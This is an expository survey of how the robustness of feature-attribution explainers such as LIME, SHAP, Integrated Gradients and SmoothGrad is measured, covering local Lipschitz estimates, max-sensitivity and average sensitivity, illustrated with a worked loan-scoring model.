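# Measuring the Robustness of Feature-Attribution Explanations

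## Feature attributions and the ways their robustness is tested

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its part in the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ with $d$ features to a single real number, and the attribution as a vector $\phi(x)$ with one entry per feature. The method that computes $\phi(x)$ is the explainer. To test robustness, researchers measure how much $\phi(x)$ changes in response to a change that should matter little or not at all.

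### A loan decision with four features

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this model and approves anyone who reaches 0.50:

$$f(x) = 0.50 + 0.01(\text{income} - 40) - 0.02(\text{debt} - 10) + 0.02(\text{years} - 5) - 0.10(\text{missed} - 1)$$

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, "years" is time in the current job, and "missed" counts recent missed payments. The numbers 40, 10, 5 and 1 are the averages over past applicants. (A real scoring model would be far less legible, which is why people want explainers. This one is linear so that a reader can check everything by hand.) One applicant scores 0.32, and the bank refuses the loan. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's distance from the average gives an attribution:

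| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | 40 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Debt | 18 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The four entries sum to −0.18, which is exactly this applicant's score minus an average applicant's score of 0.50. A refusal letter would probably list only the entries that lowered the score most. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) calls the number of features kept in the explanation its conciseness, $K$. With $K = 2$, the letter would list debt and missed payments.

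The applicant now starts paying off debt. If a clerk reruns the explainer on the same file the next morning and the new letter cites short employment instead, the applicant has no good reason to act on either letter. The same is true if the bank corrects the income figure by ten dollars and the reasons swap places. Amparore and colleagues connect the rerun case with the European Union's data-protection law, which gives people a right to information about automated decisions. They argue that if the system returns different explanations for the same case, nobody can trust the one the person happens to receive.

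Doctors have a similar problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu and an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor is supposed to compare that list with what she knows about flu and then accept or reject the prediction. She can't do this if running the explanation method again produces a different list.

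### How the main explainers work

The simplest explainer is the **plain gradient**, which attributes to each feature the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature, $\phi_i(x) = \partial f / \partial x_i$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was among the first papers to use it on image classifiers. For the loan model, the gradient is the list of weights, (0.01, −0.02, 0.02, −0.10), for every applicant. Missed payments now come first and debt only ties for second, because the gradient measures the effect of one more unit, and one more missed payment is a much bigger step than another thousand dollars of debt. The computation involves no randomness. Its best-known defect is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises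 from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it alone produced the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed **Integrated Gradients** as the repair. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image. The explainer computes gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages them, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

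$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, taken at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. In the saturating example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. The entries always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral. This method is also deterministic, and it reproduces the loan table when the baseline is the average applicant.

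**SmoothGrad** starts from a different complaint about gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took an image, moved it a tiny distance towards a slightly noisier copy that a human could not tell from the original, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The classifier got every image on the path right, yet the derivatives swung substantially. Their remedy is to add random Gaussian noise to the input $n$ times and average the $n$ gradients:

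$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the SmoothGrad experiments, maps looked good with noise of 10–20% of the input's range and changed little visibly beyond 50 samples. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth. Because the noise is random, two runs differ slightly, but the difference shrinks as the number of samples, $n$, grows.

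**LIME**, the explainer in the flu example, treats the model as a black box and needs no gradients. It draws random inputs around $x$, runs the model on them, weights each one less the farther it is from $x$, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME selects $K$ features, a number the user fixes beforehand, and sets the other coefficients to zero. For text, it draws inputs by deleting random words. For tables, the version that Amparore and colleagues describe adds Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of each feature in the training data. Amparore and colleagues found that the selected features changed between runs on the same person's record. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already argued that the procedure has several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues were too optimistic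 when they called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get small weights.

**KernelSHAP** estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a payoff among cooperating players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins a subset $S$ of the others. With $M$ features in all,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr]$$

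where $f_S(x)$ is the output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take background values, for instance the dataset averages. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression yields the same numbers. Each subset supplies one data point, and a subset of size $s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

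The four loan features have 16 subsets. Each subset of one or three features gets weight 1/4, and each of the six pairs gets 1/8. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the background score. The regression over all 16 subsets reproduces the attributions in the loan table on every run.

That quickly becomes impractical, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature. In the SHAP software as Amparore and colleagues described it in 2021, the default budget is $2M + 2^{11}$ subsets, where $M$ is the number of features. This covers every subset only up to 11 features. With 30 features, a credit file has more than a billion subsets, and the budget covers 2,108 of them. KernelSHAP then draws subsets at random, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*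 (2022) describes the draw as following the regression weights, so that the most influential subsets turn up most often. With the default budget, KernelSHAP is therefore stochastic only above 11 features, while SmoothGrad and LIME are stochastic for any number of features. Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeat its output exactly, but this only hides the dependence on the draw, because another seed would have given a different explanation.

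### What can change while the rest stays fixed

An attribution depends on the input, the trained model, the explainer's settings and, for a stochastic explainer, the random seed. Robustness tests differ in which of these they change.

Most published tests change the **input**. If the applicant's income rises from 52 to 52.1, the income entry in the loan table goes from 0.120 to 0.121, so the explanation changes by 0.001 for a change of 0.1 in the input. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of these two changes that a search finds near $x$. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity measure the change in the explanation without dividing by the change in the input, and relative stability uses proportional changes. All of these measures need a rule for which inputs count as near. Some researchers take everything within a fixed radius, others take the nearest records in the dataset,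 and some admit only neighbours that receive the same prediction. LIME normally draws new random samples for each new input, so a test meant to change only the input also changes the samples unless the experimenter controls the seed.

Changing only the **seed** means rerunning the explainer on the same input and model. Amparore and colleagues introduced reiteration similarity, the average overlap between the sets of features that these runs select. It ignores the features' weights, but other measures compare weights or rankings.

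The **settings** include LIME's distance weighting, SmoothGrad's noise level and the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Changing them can have a large effect even when nothing has gone wrong. If the bank uses an all-zero applicant as the baseline instead of the average one, the loan attribution becomes +0.52 for income, −0.36 for debt, +0.06 for years in the job and −0.20 for missed payments. Income replaces debt as the largest entry, and years in the job now count in the applicant's favour instead of against them. Both vectors are correct, because they explain the applicant's score relative to different people. The central point of Sarpong and Commey's survey is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that an attribution means something only relative to the reference, perturbations and other choices behind it. Switching to a different explainer changes more of these choices.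 They cite a 2022 comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods across four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their own diagnosis in 2026 is that many such disagreements come from differences in these choices. It therefore seems wrong to treat every difference between settings as instability, but a user who doesn't know which baseline the bank chose still has a problem.

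The **trained model** can change too. A developer can retrain on the same data with a different random initialisation and explain the same input again. The new attributions may differ because the new model relies on different features, even if it predicts equally well.

Without changing any of these, global consistency measures how often inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction, however far apart the inputs are. For example, a second applicant has average income and job tenure, a debt of only 2 and no missed payments. The attributions are +0.16 for debt and +0.10 for missed payments, the score is 0.76, and the bank approves the application. If each letter names only the two features that pushed hardest towards the bank's decision, this applicant and the refused one are both told debt and missed payments. Rerunning the explainer or slightly changing the inputs would never reveal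 that opposite decisions got the same explanation.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Model, settings, ideally the seed | Local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity, average sensitivity, relative stability |
| Random seed | Input, model, settings | Reiteration similarity; agreement of weights and rankings across runs |
| Explainer's settings | Input, model, seed | Similarity of attributions across settings |
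| Trained model | Input, settings, seed | Agreement of weights and rankings across retrained models |
| None of these: the test compares inputs that share an explanation | Model, explainer | Global consistency |

### Stability, robustness, consistency

Authors use different names for these tests. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the automatic metrics for evaluating explanations, found 362 papers that proposed original ones, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by what they do. DFKI, the German research centre where they work, publishes the groups as an online catalogue, and three of its entries separate tests that other authors often treat as one. "Neighbourhood continuity" covers tests that change the input, including the Lipschitz, sensitivity and relative-stability metrics. "Setup consistency" covers tests that repeat the explanation for the same input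 and model, including the one from Amparore and colleagues. DFKI notes that only nondeterministic explainers need these tests. "Hyperparameter sensitivity" covers tests that keep the input and vary the explainer's configuration. One paper listed there uses such a test to choose the settings, adjusting them step by step until the explanations stop changing.

The terminology is inconsistent. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) use "stability" to mean resistance to slight changes in the input, but part of their definition also covers variation between runs. Quantus, a widely used evaluation toolkit, calls resistance to input changes "robustness". The review by Dembinsky and colleagues attributes the term "stability" to three papers in one passage and "robustness" to the same three in another. It adopts "continuity", partly to avoid confusion with the robustness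 of the model itself.

"Consistency" has several meanings, apart from global consistency, which is a separate concept. In some work, going back to 1995, it means that repeated runs give equivalent results. Others extend it to agreement between different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. For Lundberg and Lee, consistency is a mathematical property of an explainer: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution must not decrease. KernelSHAP's exact values provably have this property, but two sampled runs can still disagree.

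The word "sensitivity" can refer to a desirable property or an undesirable one. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom that every explainer should satisfy: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Max-sensitivity, however, is something researchers usually want to be small. An explainer can satisfy the axiom and have low max-sensitivity, as Integrated Gradients does for the loan model.

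## Local Lipschitz continuity

The explanation for a loan decision should barely change if the applicant's income rises by ten dollars, but it may reasonably change a lot if income rises by ten thousand. Lipschitz continuity expresses this by limiting the change in a function's output to at most a constant $L$ times the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed this constant as a measure of how robust an explanation is.

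### The definition, and why it is local

In their definition, an attribution $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz if for every input $x_0$ there exist a radius $\delta > 0$ and a number $L$ such that

$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_0)\| \le L\,\|x - x_0\|$$

The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. Both $\delta$ and $L$ may differ from one input to the next, and a small $L$ means that the explanation is steady around $x_0$. (One end of every comparison is $x_0$ itself. Textbooks usually require the inequality for every pair of points in the neighbourhood, which is stricter.)

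With the weights in the loan table, the loan model's explanation changes by 0.01 for each additional thousand of income, by 0.02 for each additional thousand of debt or year in the job, and by 0.10 for each additional missed payment. No combination of these changes gives a higher ratio than missed payments alone, so the Lipschitz constant is $L = 0.10$ for every applicant. The plain gradient is the same for every applicant, so its constant is 0.

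The usual textbook definition is global, with one $L$ for all pairs of inputs. A local constant is more useful because the worst spot anywhere in the input space determines the global one. Suppose the bank adds a rule that takes 0.30 off the score of anyone whose debt exceeds 40. Exact Shapley values attribute this penalty to debt. Two applicants with debts of 39.99 and 40.01 then get debt attributions about 0.30 apart, a ratio of about 15, and closer pairs give higher ratios without limit, so no finite global constant exists. The local constant for the refused applicant, whose debt is 18, is still 0.10. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rejected the global definition because nobody has reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs. That reason isn't quite right, since the global inequality also lets explanations differ more as inputs get farther apart.

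Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had two arguments for wanting a small constant. An explanation that claims to hold around a point should stay roughly the same around it, and people may want to use the explanation in place of the model for nearby inputs. For gradients the second argument has an exact form. If the gradient at $x_0$ is $g$, and its Lipschitz constant within some radius is $L$, then for every $x$ within that radius

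$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - g\cdot(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

so a reader who knows $L$ also knows how far to trust a straight-line forecast. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) contains a related theorem. A gradient published together with its radius and constant leaves a strictly less flexible set of candidate models than the prediction alone does. Without those two numbers, a gradient tells the reader nothing definite about any other input, because the model could bend immediately.

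### Two ways to estimate it

For a real explainer $L$ is almost never known, so somebody has to search for it. The first estimator looks for the worst neighbour in a ball $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$ of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input:

$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\varepsilon(x_i),\; x_j \ne x_i} \frac{\|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

The second looks only at inputs that occur in a dataset $X$:

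$$\tilde L_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\; 0 < \|x_i - x_j\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write "argmax" in both formulas. Strictly, "argmax" denotes the neighbour that maximises the ratio, but they plot and discuss the maximum value, which later papers denote with "max".

The ball version is hard to compute because most explainers are not differentiable from end to end, so gradient ascent on the ratio usually isn't possible, and every trial neighbour requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation. This method computes explanations for $x_i$ and a few neighbours, fits a statistical model of how the ratio depends on the neighbour, and next tries a neighbour where the predicted ratio or its uncertainty is high. The estimate is the highest ratio found within the budget of trials, and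 it can be lower than the true maximum.

In practice they searched a box instead of a ball, letting each feature move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently, because box constraints are easier for the optimiser. The difference is large in high dimensions. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the corner of a box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the centre.

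In the dataset version, the experimenter explains every record once and compares the pairs that are close enough together, so no search is needed. This suits categorical data, where fractional values such as half a missed payment or 30% of a marital status make no sense, and data whose realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. However, this version is weaker because the dataset may contain no record close enough to the one in question to compare.

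### A nearly straight model with a restless gradient

The following model has one feature:

$$f(x) = x + \frac{\sin(100x)}{100}$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, and on a plot of ordinary size it would look like a straight line. Its gradient, $1 + \cos(100x)$, varies between 0 and 2. Between $x = 0.6283$ and $x = 0.6597$, the gradient falls from 2, double the straight line's, to 0, while the prediction rises only from 0.6283 to 0.6597. The change in gradient is about 64 times the change in input, which is 0.0314. The derivative of the gradient is $-100\sin(100x)$, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant is 100.

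Integrated Gradients attributions must sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so with one feature and baseline 0, the only attribution is $f(x)$ itself. Its slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which never exceeds 2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Between the same two inputs, the attribution rises from 0.6283 to 0.6597.

Both explainers describe this model correctly. The gradient gives the effect of an infinitely small step, and the model's slope does vary that way. But using the gradient at 0.6283 to predict the effect of adding 0.0314 gives a rise of 0.063, twice the actual rise.

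The estimate also depends on the search radius $\varepsilon$. Very close to $x = 0.6283$, the gradient is almost constant, so the estimate there is only about 5 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It rises to about 72 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the search then reaches a neighbour 0.023 away. Both estimates are valid, but an estimate is hard to interpret if its radius isn't reported.

The example also does not prove that Integrated Gradients is stable in general. The method is unstable for the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small neural network can compute exactly, with baseline (0, 0). For the input (1.00, 0.99), the first feature is larger all along the path from the baseline, so it gets the whole attribution, (1, 0). For (0.99, 1.00), the attribution is (0, 1). The model predicts 1.00 for both inputs, which are 0.014 apart, but the explanations are 1.41 apart. The ratio of these distances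 is 100, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach each other from opposite sides of the diagonal.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the change in an explanation using the stability of the model. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and the explanation by at most $L_E$ times the change in the output, then an input change $\delta$ moves the explanation by at most $L_E L\,\|\delta\|$. The bound is tight because a constructed case attains it exactly. However, the second assumption implies that two inputs with the same output have the same explanation, which is false even for the loan model. If the applicant's income rises by 2 and debt by 1, the score stays at 0.32, but the income entry rises by 0.02 and the debt entry falls by 0.02. No finite $L_E$ covers this case, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary attributions of an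 ordinary linear model.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with two classifiers on synthetic data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave steady attributions for a linear support vector machine. For a two-layer neural network, their attributions varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and those from one method often conflicted with those from the other.

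They then measured LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and three other explainers. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it up at every layer. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the prediction changes. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 throughout and allowed the optimiser 200 calls per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

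| Data | Model | Inputs tested | Explainers | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI, a public repository of mostly small datasets | Random forest | 200 test points according to the text, 100 according to a caption | LIME, SHAP | Optimiser's search |
| COMPAS, criminal-justice records | Logistic regression | Test set of about 600 | LIME, SHAP | Other test records |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 100 test images | Gradient-based and perturbation-based | Optimiser's search |
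| ImageNet photographs | ResNet, a deep image classifier | A few images | Saliency shown | Optimiser's search |

Only LIME and SHAP could be used on the UCI data, because the other explainers need access to a network's gradients or activations. For one record in the Boston housing data, the optimiser found a neighbour with almost identical values but a considerably different explanation.

COMPAS consists of categorical variables, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the dataset estimator and showed the worst pair in the test set. They do not explain how they scaled these records. The scaling matters because if a category is coded as 0 or 1, two records that differ in it are at least 1 apart, and a radius of 0.1 would include no neighbours.

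For MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first added random Gaussian noise to one digit three times. The probability of the predicted class hardly changed, yet the explanations varied even though the noise was not chosen adversarially, and those from LIME and occlusion varied dramatically. They then ran an optimiser's search over 100 digits and found that small perturbations significantly affected every explainer, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME's use of superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels that it treats as single features. LIME keeps only a few superpixels, so if one drops out of the selection, a whole region of the explanation disappears.

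Calculating statistics over a dataset of 224 × 224 pixel photographs would have required too much compute. The paper's example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The optimiser found a version that people can barely tell from the original. The ResNet's probability for the correct class changed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map was very different.

They concluded that most explainers of the time were not robust, and that those which perturb inputs, such as LIME, did worse than those which use gradients. The first conclusion holds up well, because one bad neighbour is enough to show that an explanation is fragile at that point. The ranking is less secure. The unequal budgets support it, since LIME came out worst with only a fifth of the trials. But the paper describes no control of the random seed, so some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to the input may be variation it would have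 shown on the unchanged image. The seven explainers also produce numbers on different scales, and the ratio does not correct for this.

### A later use: finding where explanations are shaky

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, applied the estimate to SHAP explanations of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the seven closest training records. They used ten UCI datasets with normalised features and took 30 samples around each test record, within the same radius of 0.1 as the 2018 paper. They credit the 30 samples to that paper, but it reports 200 or 40 optimiser calls, which are steps in a directed search rather than random samples.

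They asked whether a user could predict where SHAP would be unstable. They separated aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that overlap in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, and computed the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the Lipschitz estimate. With an uncertainty measure that also uses seven neighbours, the correlation over all test records ranged from 0.68 on the Iris flower data to −0.31 on the Wine data. After they discarded the 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation on Wine rose to 0.52, and every dataset except Sonar (−0.05) showed a statistically significant positive correlation, nine of the ten in all. Two other uncertainty measures gave weaker correlations, mostly between 0.1 and 0.45.

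This is useful if it lets a bank flag applicants whose explanations are likely to be unstable, but it also follows partly from how the classifier works. A classifier that counts the labels of seven neighbours changes its score by a seventh whenever one neighbour is replaced by another of a different class, and such replacements are most common where classes overlap. Zhu and colleagues may mostly have detected places where the model's score changes abruptly, and it is debatable whether explanations should be stable there.

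### The global version returns as an axiom

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists "Lipschitz Stability" as an axiom. It requires a single finite $L$ that works for every pair of inputs, however far apart. They cite the 2018 paper as their source, although that paper considered and rejected this global form.

As an axiom, the inequality is pass or fail, and an explainer passes if the inequality holds for any finite constant. The gradient of the sine model passes with $L = 100$, and it would pass with a million. The axiom excludes jumps and slopes that grow without bound, and jumps are common. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of such a network consists of straight pieces, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where the pieces meet. They also note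 that attributions from TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree models, are piecewise constant.

The local estimate gives odd results for piecewise-constant explanations. The gradient of a single ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, is 0 below zero and 1 above it. At $x = 0.05$ the nearest input with a different gradient is 0.05 away, so the estimate is $1/0.05 = 20$. At $x = 0.001$ it is 1,000, and at $x = 0.2$, with a search radius of 0.1, it is 0. The gradient is 1 at all three points and the jump is the same size, so the estimate only reflects how close the input is to zero. The same applies to exact SHAP values for a random forest, which change only when a feature crosses one of the forest's thresholds.

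A weaker axiom in the same survey requires only that $\phi$ be continuous. Sarpong and Commey mark Integrated Gradients as meeting it because the gradient is integrable. Integrated Gradients is continuous for smooth models, but the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example shows that it need not be for ReLU networks. They also mark LIME as continuous because its local fit is smooth, but elsewhere they list sampling as a cause of instability in LIME. These two claims are compatible only if the first describes an idealised LIME with unlimited samples, whereas LIME in practice uses a finite number.

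*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) defines a stability index between 0 and 1, based on the average change in an explanation over several perturbed copies of the input. The change is measured relative to the explanation's size, with more weight on higher-ranked features. One of the paper's theorems links the index to a local Lipschitz constant $L$. The proof shows that the weighted change for each copy is at most $L$ times the size of the perturbation times the length of the weight vector, so a small $L$ keeps the index high. However, using this as a guarantee requires an upper bound on $L$, and a search for the worst neighbour gives only a lower bound.

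### Changing the units changes the answer

Both estimates generally have units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call them unitless. In the loan table, the attributions are in points of score and the features are in thousands of dollars, years and counts, so the ratio is in points of score per unit of the features. Suppose the bank decides to measure every feature in standard deviations, which among past applicants are 20 for income, 8 for debt, 4 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments. Or suppose it reports scores out of 100 instead of out of 1. Neither decision changes the model or the explanation in substance.

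| Units | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Features in standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Original features, score out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Standardising the features doubles the Lipschitz constant and changes the worst direction from missed payments to income. It also widens the neighbourhood along income, where a radius of 0.1 now allows a change of two thousand dollars instead of a hundred.

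Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that no single value is ideal and that what counts as reasonable depends on the application, so they compare explainers with one another. But changing the units of the input can reverse such a comparison. In the sine example, the gradient had constant 100 and Integrated Gradients had constant 2. If the feature is measured in hundredths, so that 0.6283 becomes 62.83, the model becomes $f(z) = z/100 + \sin(z)/100$ and makes the same predictions. Its gradient is $(1 + \cos z)/100$, with constant 0.01, while Integrated Gradients still returns $f(z)$, with constant 0.02. The gradient looked fifty times less stable than Integrated Gradients before the change and looks twice as stable after it. A gradient is already a change per unit of input, so rescaling the input affects its ratio twice and the ratio of Integrated Gradients only once.

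Even with fixed units, multiplying an explainer's output by 0.01 makes the estimate a hundred times lower, though every ranking and picture made from the output stays the same. Dividing each attribution vector by its length before comparing removes this effect, and standardising the features at least makes the input units explicit. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates attributions of a model's uncertainty. Earlier work had used local Lipschitz continuity for this, but the paper replaces the plain ratio with a proportional one. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's value and the change in each attribution by that attribution's value, so a switch from dollars to thousands of dollars mostly cancels out. The drawback is that it divides by attributions that may be close to zero.

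The plain estimate is more reliable for comparing test records under the same model, explainer and units, because rescaling the scores doesn't change how the records rank. The rank correlations that Zhu and colleagues computed within each dataset use this kind of comparison.

### Rerun noise in the ratio

A stochastic explainer causes a worse problem. Suppose two runs on the same applicant typically give attribution vectors 0.05 apart. Picking a closer neighbour shrinks the denominator of the ratio but not this difference. At a distance of 0.001, noise alone contributes $0.05/0.001 = 50$ to the ratio.

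To see how badly this distorts the estimate, give the loan explanation with true constant 0.10 some random noise, independent from run to run. If $s$ is the root-mean-square difference between two runs on the same input, and $d$ is the distance to the neighbour, then in the worst direction the root-mean-square ratio is

$$\sqrt{L^2 + \frac{s^2}{d^2}}$$

With $L = 0.10$ and $s = 0.05$ this gives:

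| Distance to the neighbour | Ratio without noise | Ratio with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 500 |

Noise accounts for most of the ratio even at the edge of the usual radius. Closer in, it accounts for nearly all of it, and the ratio has no finite maximum over the neighbourhood. Searching for the largest ratio makes the problem worse because it favours very close neighbours and runs where the noise happened to be large. The estimate then depends mainly on how close to the input the optimiser searched and how many evaluations it made.

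Averaging reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of runs, so bringing its contribution at distance 0.001 down from 50 to 0.10 would require averaging 250,000 runs for each explanation. Giving both inputs the same random seed takes far less computation. KernelSHAP then draws the same subsets of features for both, and much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. The ratio then measures sensitivity to the input for one particular draw, and the variation between draws must be measured separately. Setting a minimum distance between the inputs also keeps the ratio finite, but the result then depends largely on the minimum chosen.

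In the reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose, one item covers random seeds and variance estimates, and another can be met with an empirical Lipschitz estimate. For a stochastic explainer, the Lipschitz estimate is hard to interpret without the variance estimates. A simple check is to run the explainer several times on the original input, measure how much the results differ, and compare that with the change in the explanation between the original input and its worst neighbour. If the two are about the same size, the Lipschitz estimate is just rerun noise divided by the small distance between the two inputs.

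## Sensitivity to small input changes

One way to stop rerun noise from blowing up at short distances is to leave out the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, take the largest change in the explanation that any input within a distance $r$ can produce, and call it max-sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

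In the noisy loan example, two runs on the same applicant differ by 0.05. At a distance of 0.001, this noise adds about 50 to the Lipschitz ratio, but only about 0.05 to the change in the explanation before dividing by distance. Even 0.05 is large compared with the change in the loan explanation itself, which is at most 0.01 within a radius of 0.1, so experimenters need to control the seed for this measure too.

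Max-sensitivity is also less affected by jumps in the attributions. The gradient of a single ReLU had Lipschitz estimates of 20 at $x = 0.05$ and 1,000 at $x = 0.001$. With $r = 0.1$, its max-sensitivity is 1 at both points, which is the size of the jump. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing max-sensitivity, which is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, while the Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded for gradients of ReLU networks.

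### The largest change and the average change

A single bad neighbour determines max-sensitivity. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define an average version alongside their own maximum. They take as neighbours only records from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that lie within $r$ of $x$ and receive the same prediction:

$$\mathcal{N}_r = \{z \in \mathcal{D} : \rho(x, z) \le r,\; f(z) = f(x)\}$$

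$$\mu_A(x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\bigl(\phi(x), \phi(z)\bigr)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

Here $f$ is the predicted class, $\rho$ and $D$ are the distances the user chooses for inputs and explanations, and $P_x$ is the weight given to each neighbour. If all neighbours have equal weight, average sensitivity is the ordinary mean of the changes.

Suppose the bank's files contain four records within distance 5 of the refused applicant, who has an income of 52, a debt of 18, three years in the job and two missed payments:

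| How the neighbour differs | Decision | Distance | Change in attribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 53 | Refused | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Debt 20 | Refused | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Three missed payments | Refused | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debt 14, one missed payment | Approved | 4.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Among the three refused neighbours, the explanation changes by at most 0.10 and by 0.05 on average. Including the approved neighbour would raise these figures to 0.13 and 0.07 but leave the largest ratio, the Lipschitz estimate, at 0.10. The approved applicant's explanation differs most, but that applicant is also farthest from the original one, and only the Lipschitz estimate accounts for distance.

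Bhatt and colleagues prove that a weighted mix of two explainers has an average sensitivity no higher than the weighted average of their individual sensitivities. They also describe the mix as no more sensitive than either explainer alone, which doesn't follow. For example, an equal mix of the loan attribution and a constant vector has half the loan attribution's sensitivity, which is more than the constant's sensitivity of zero.

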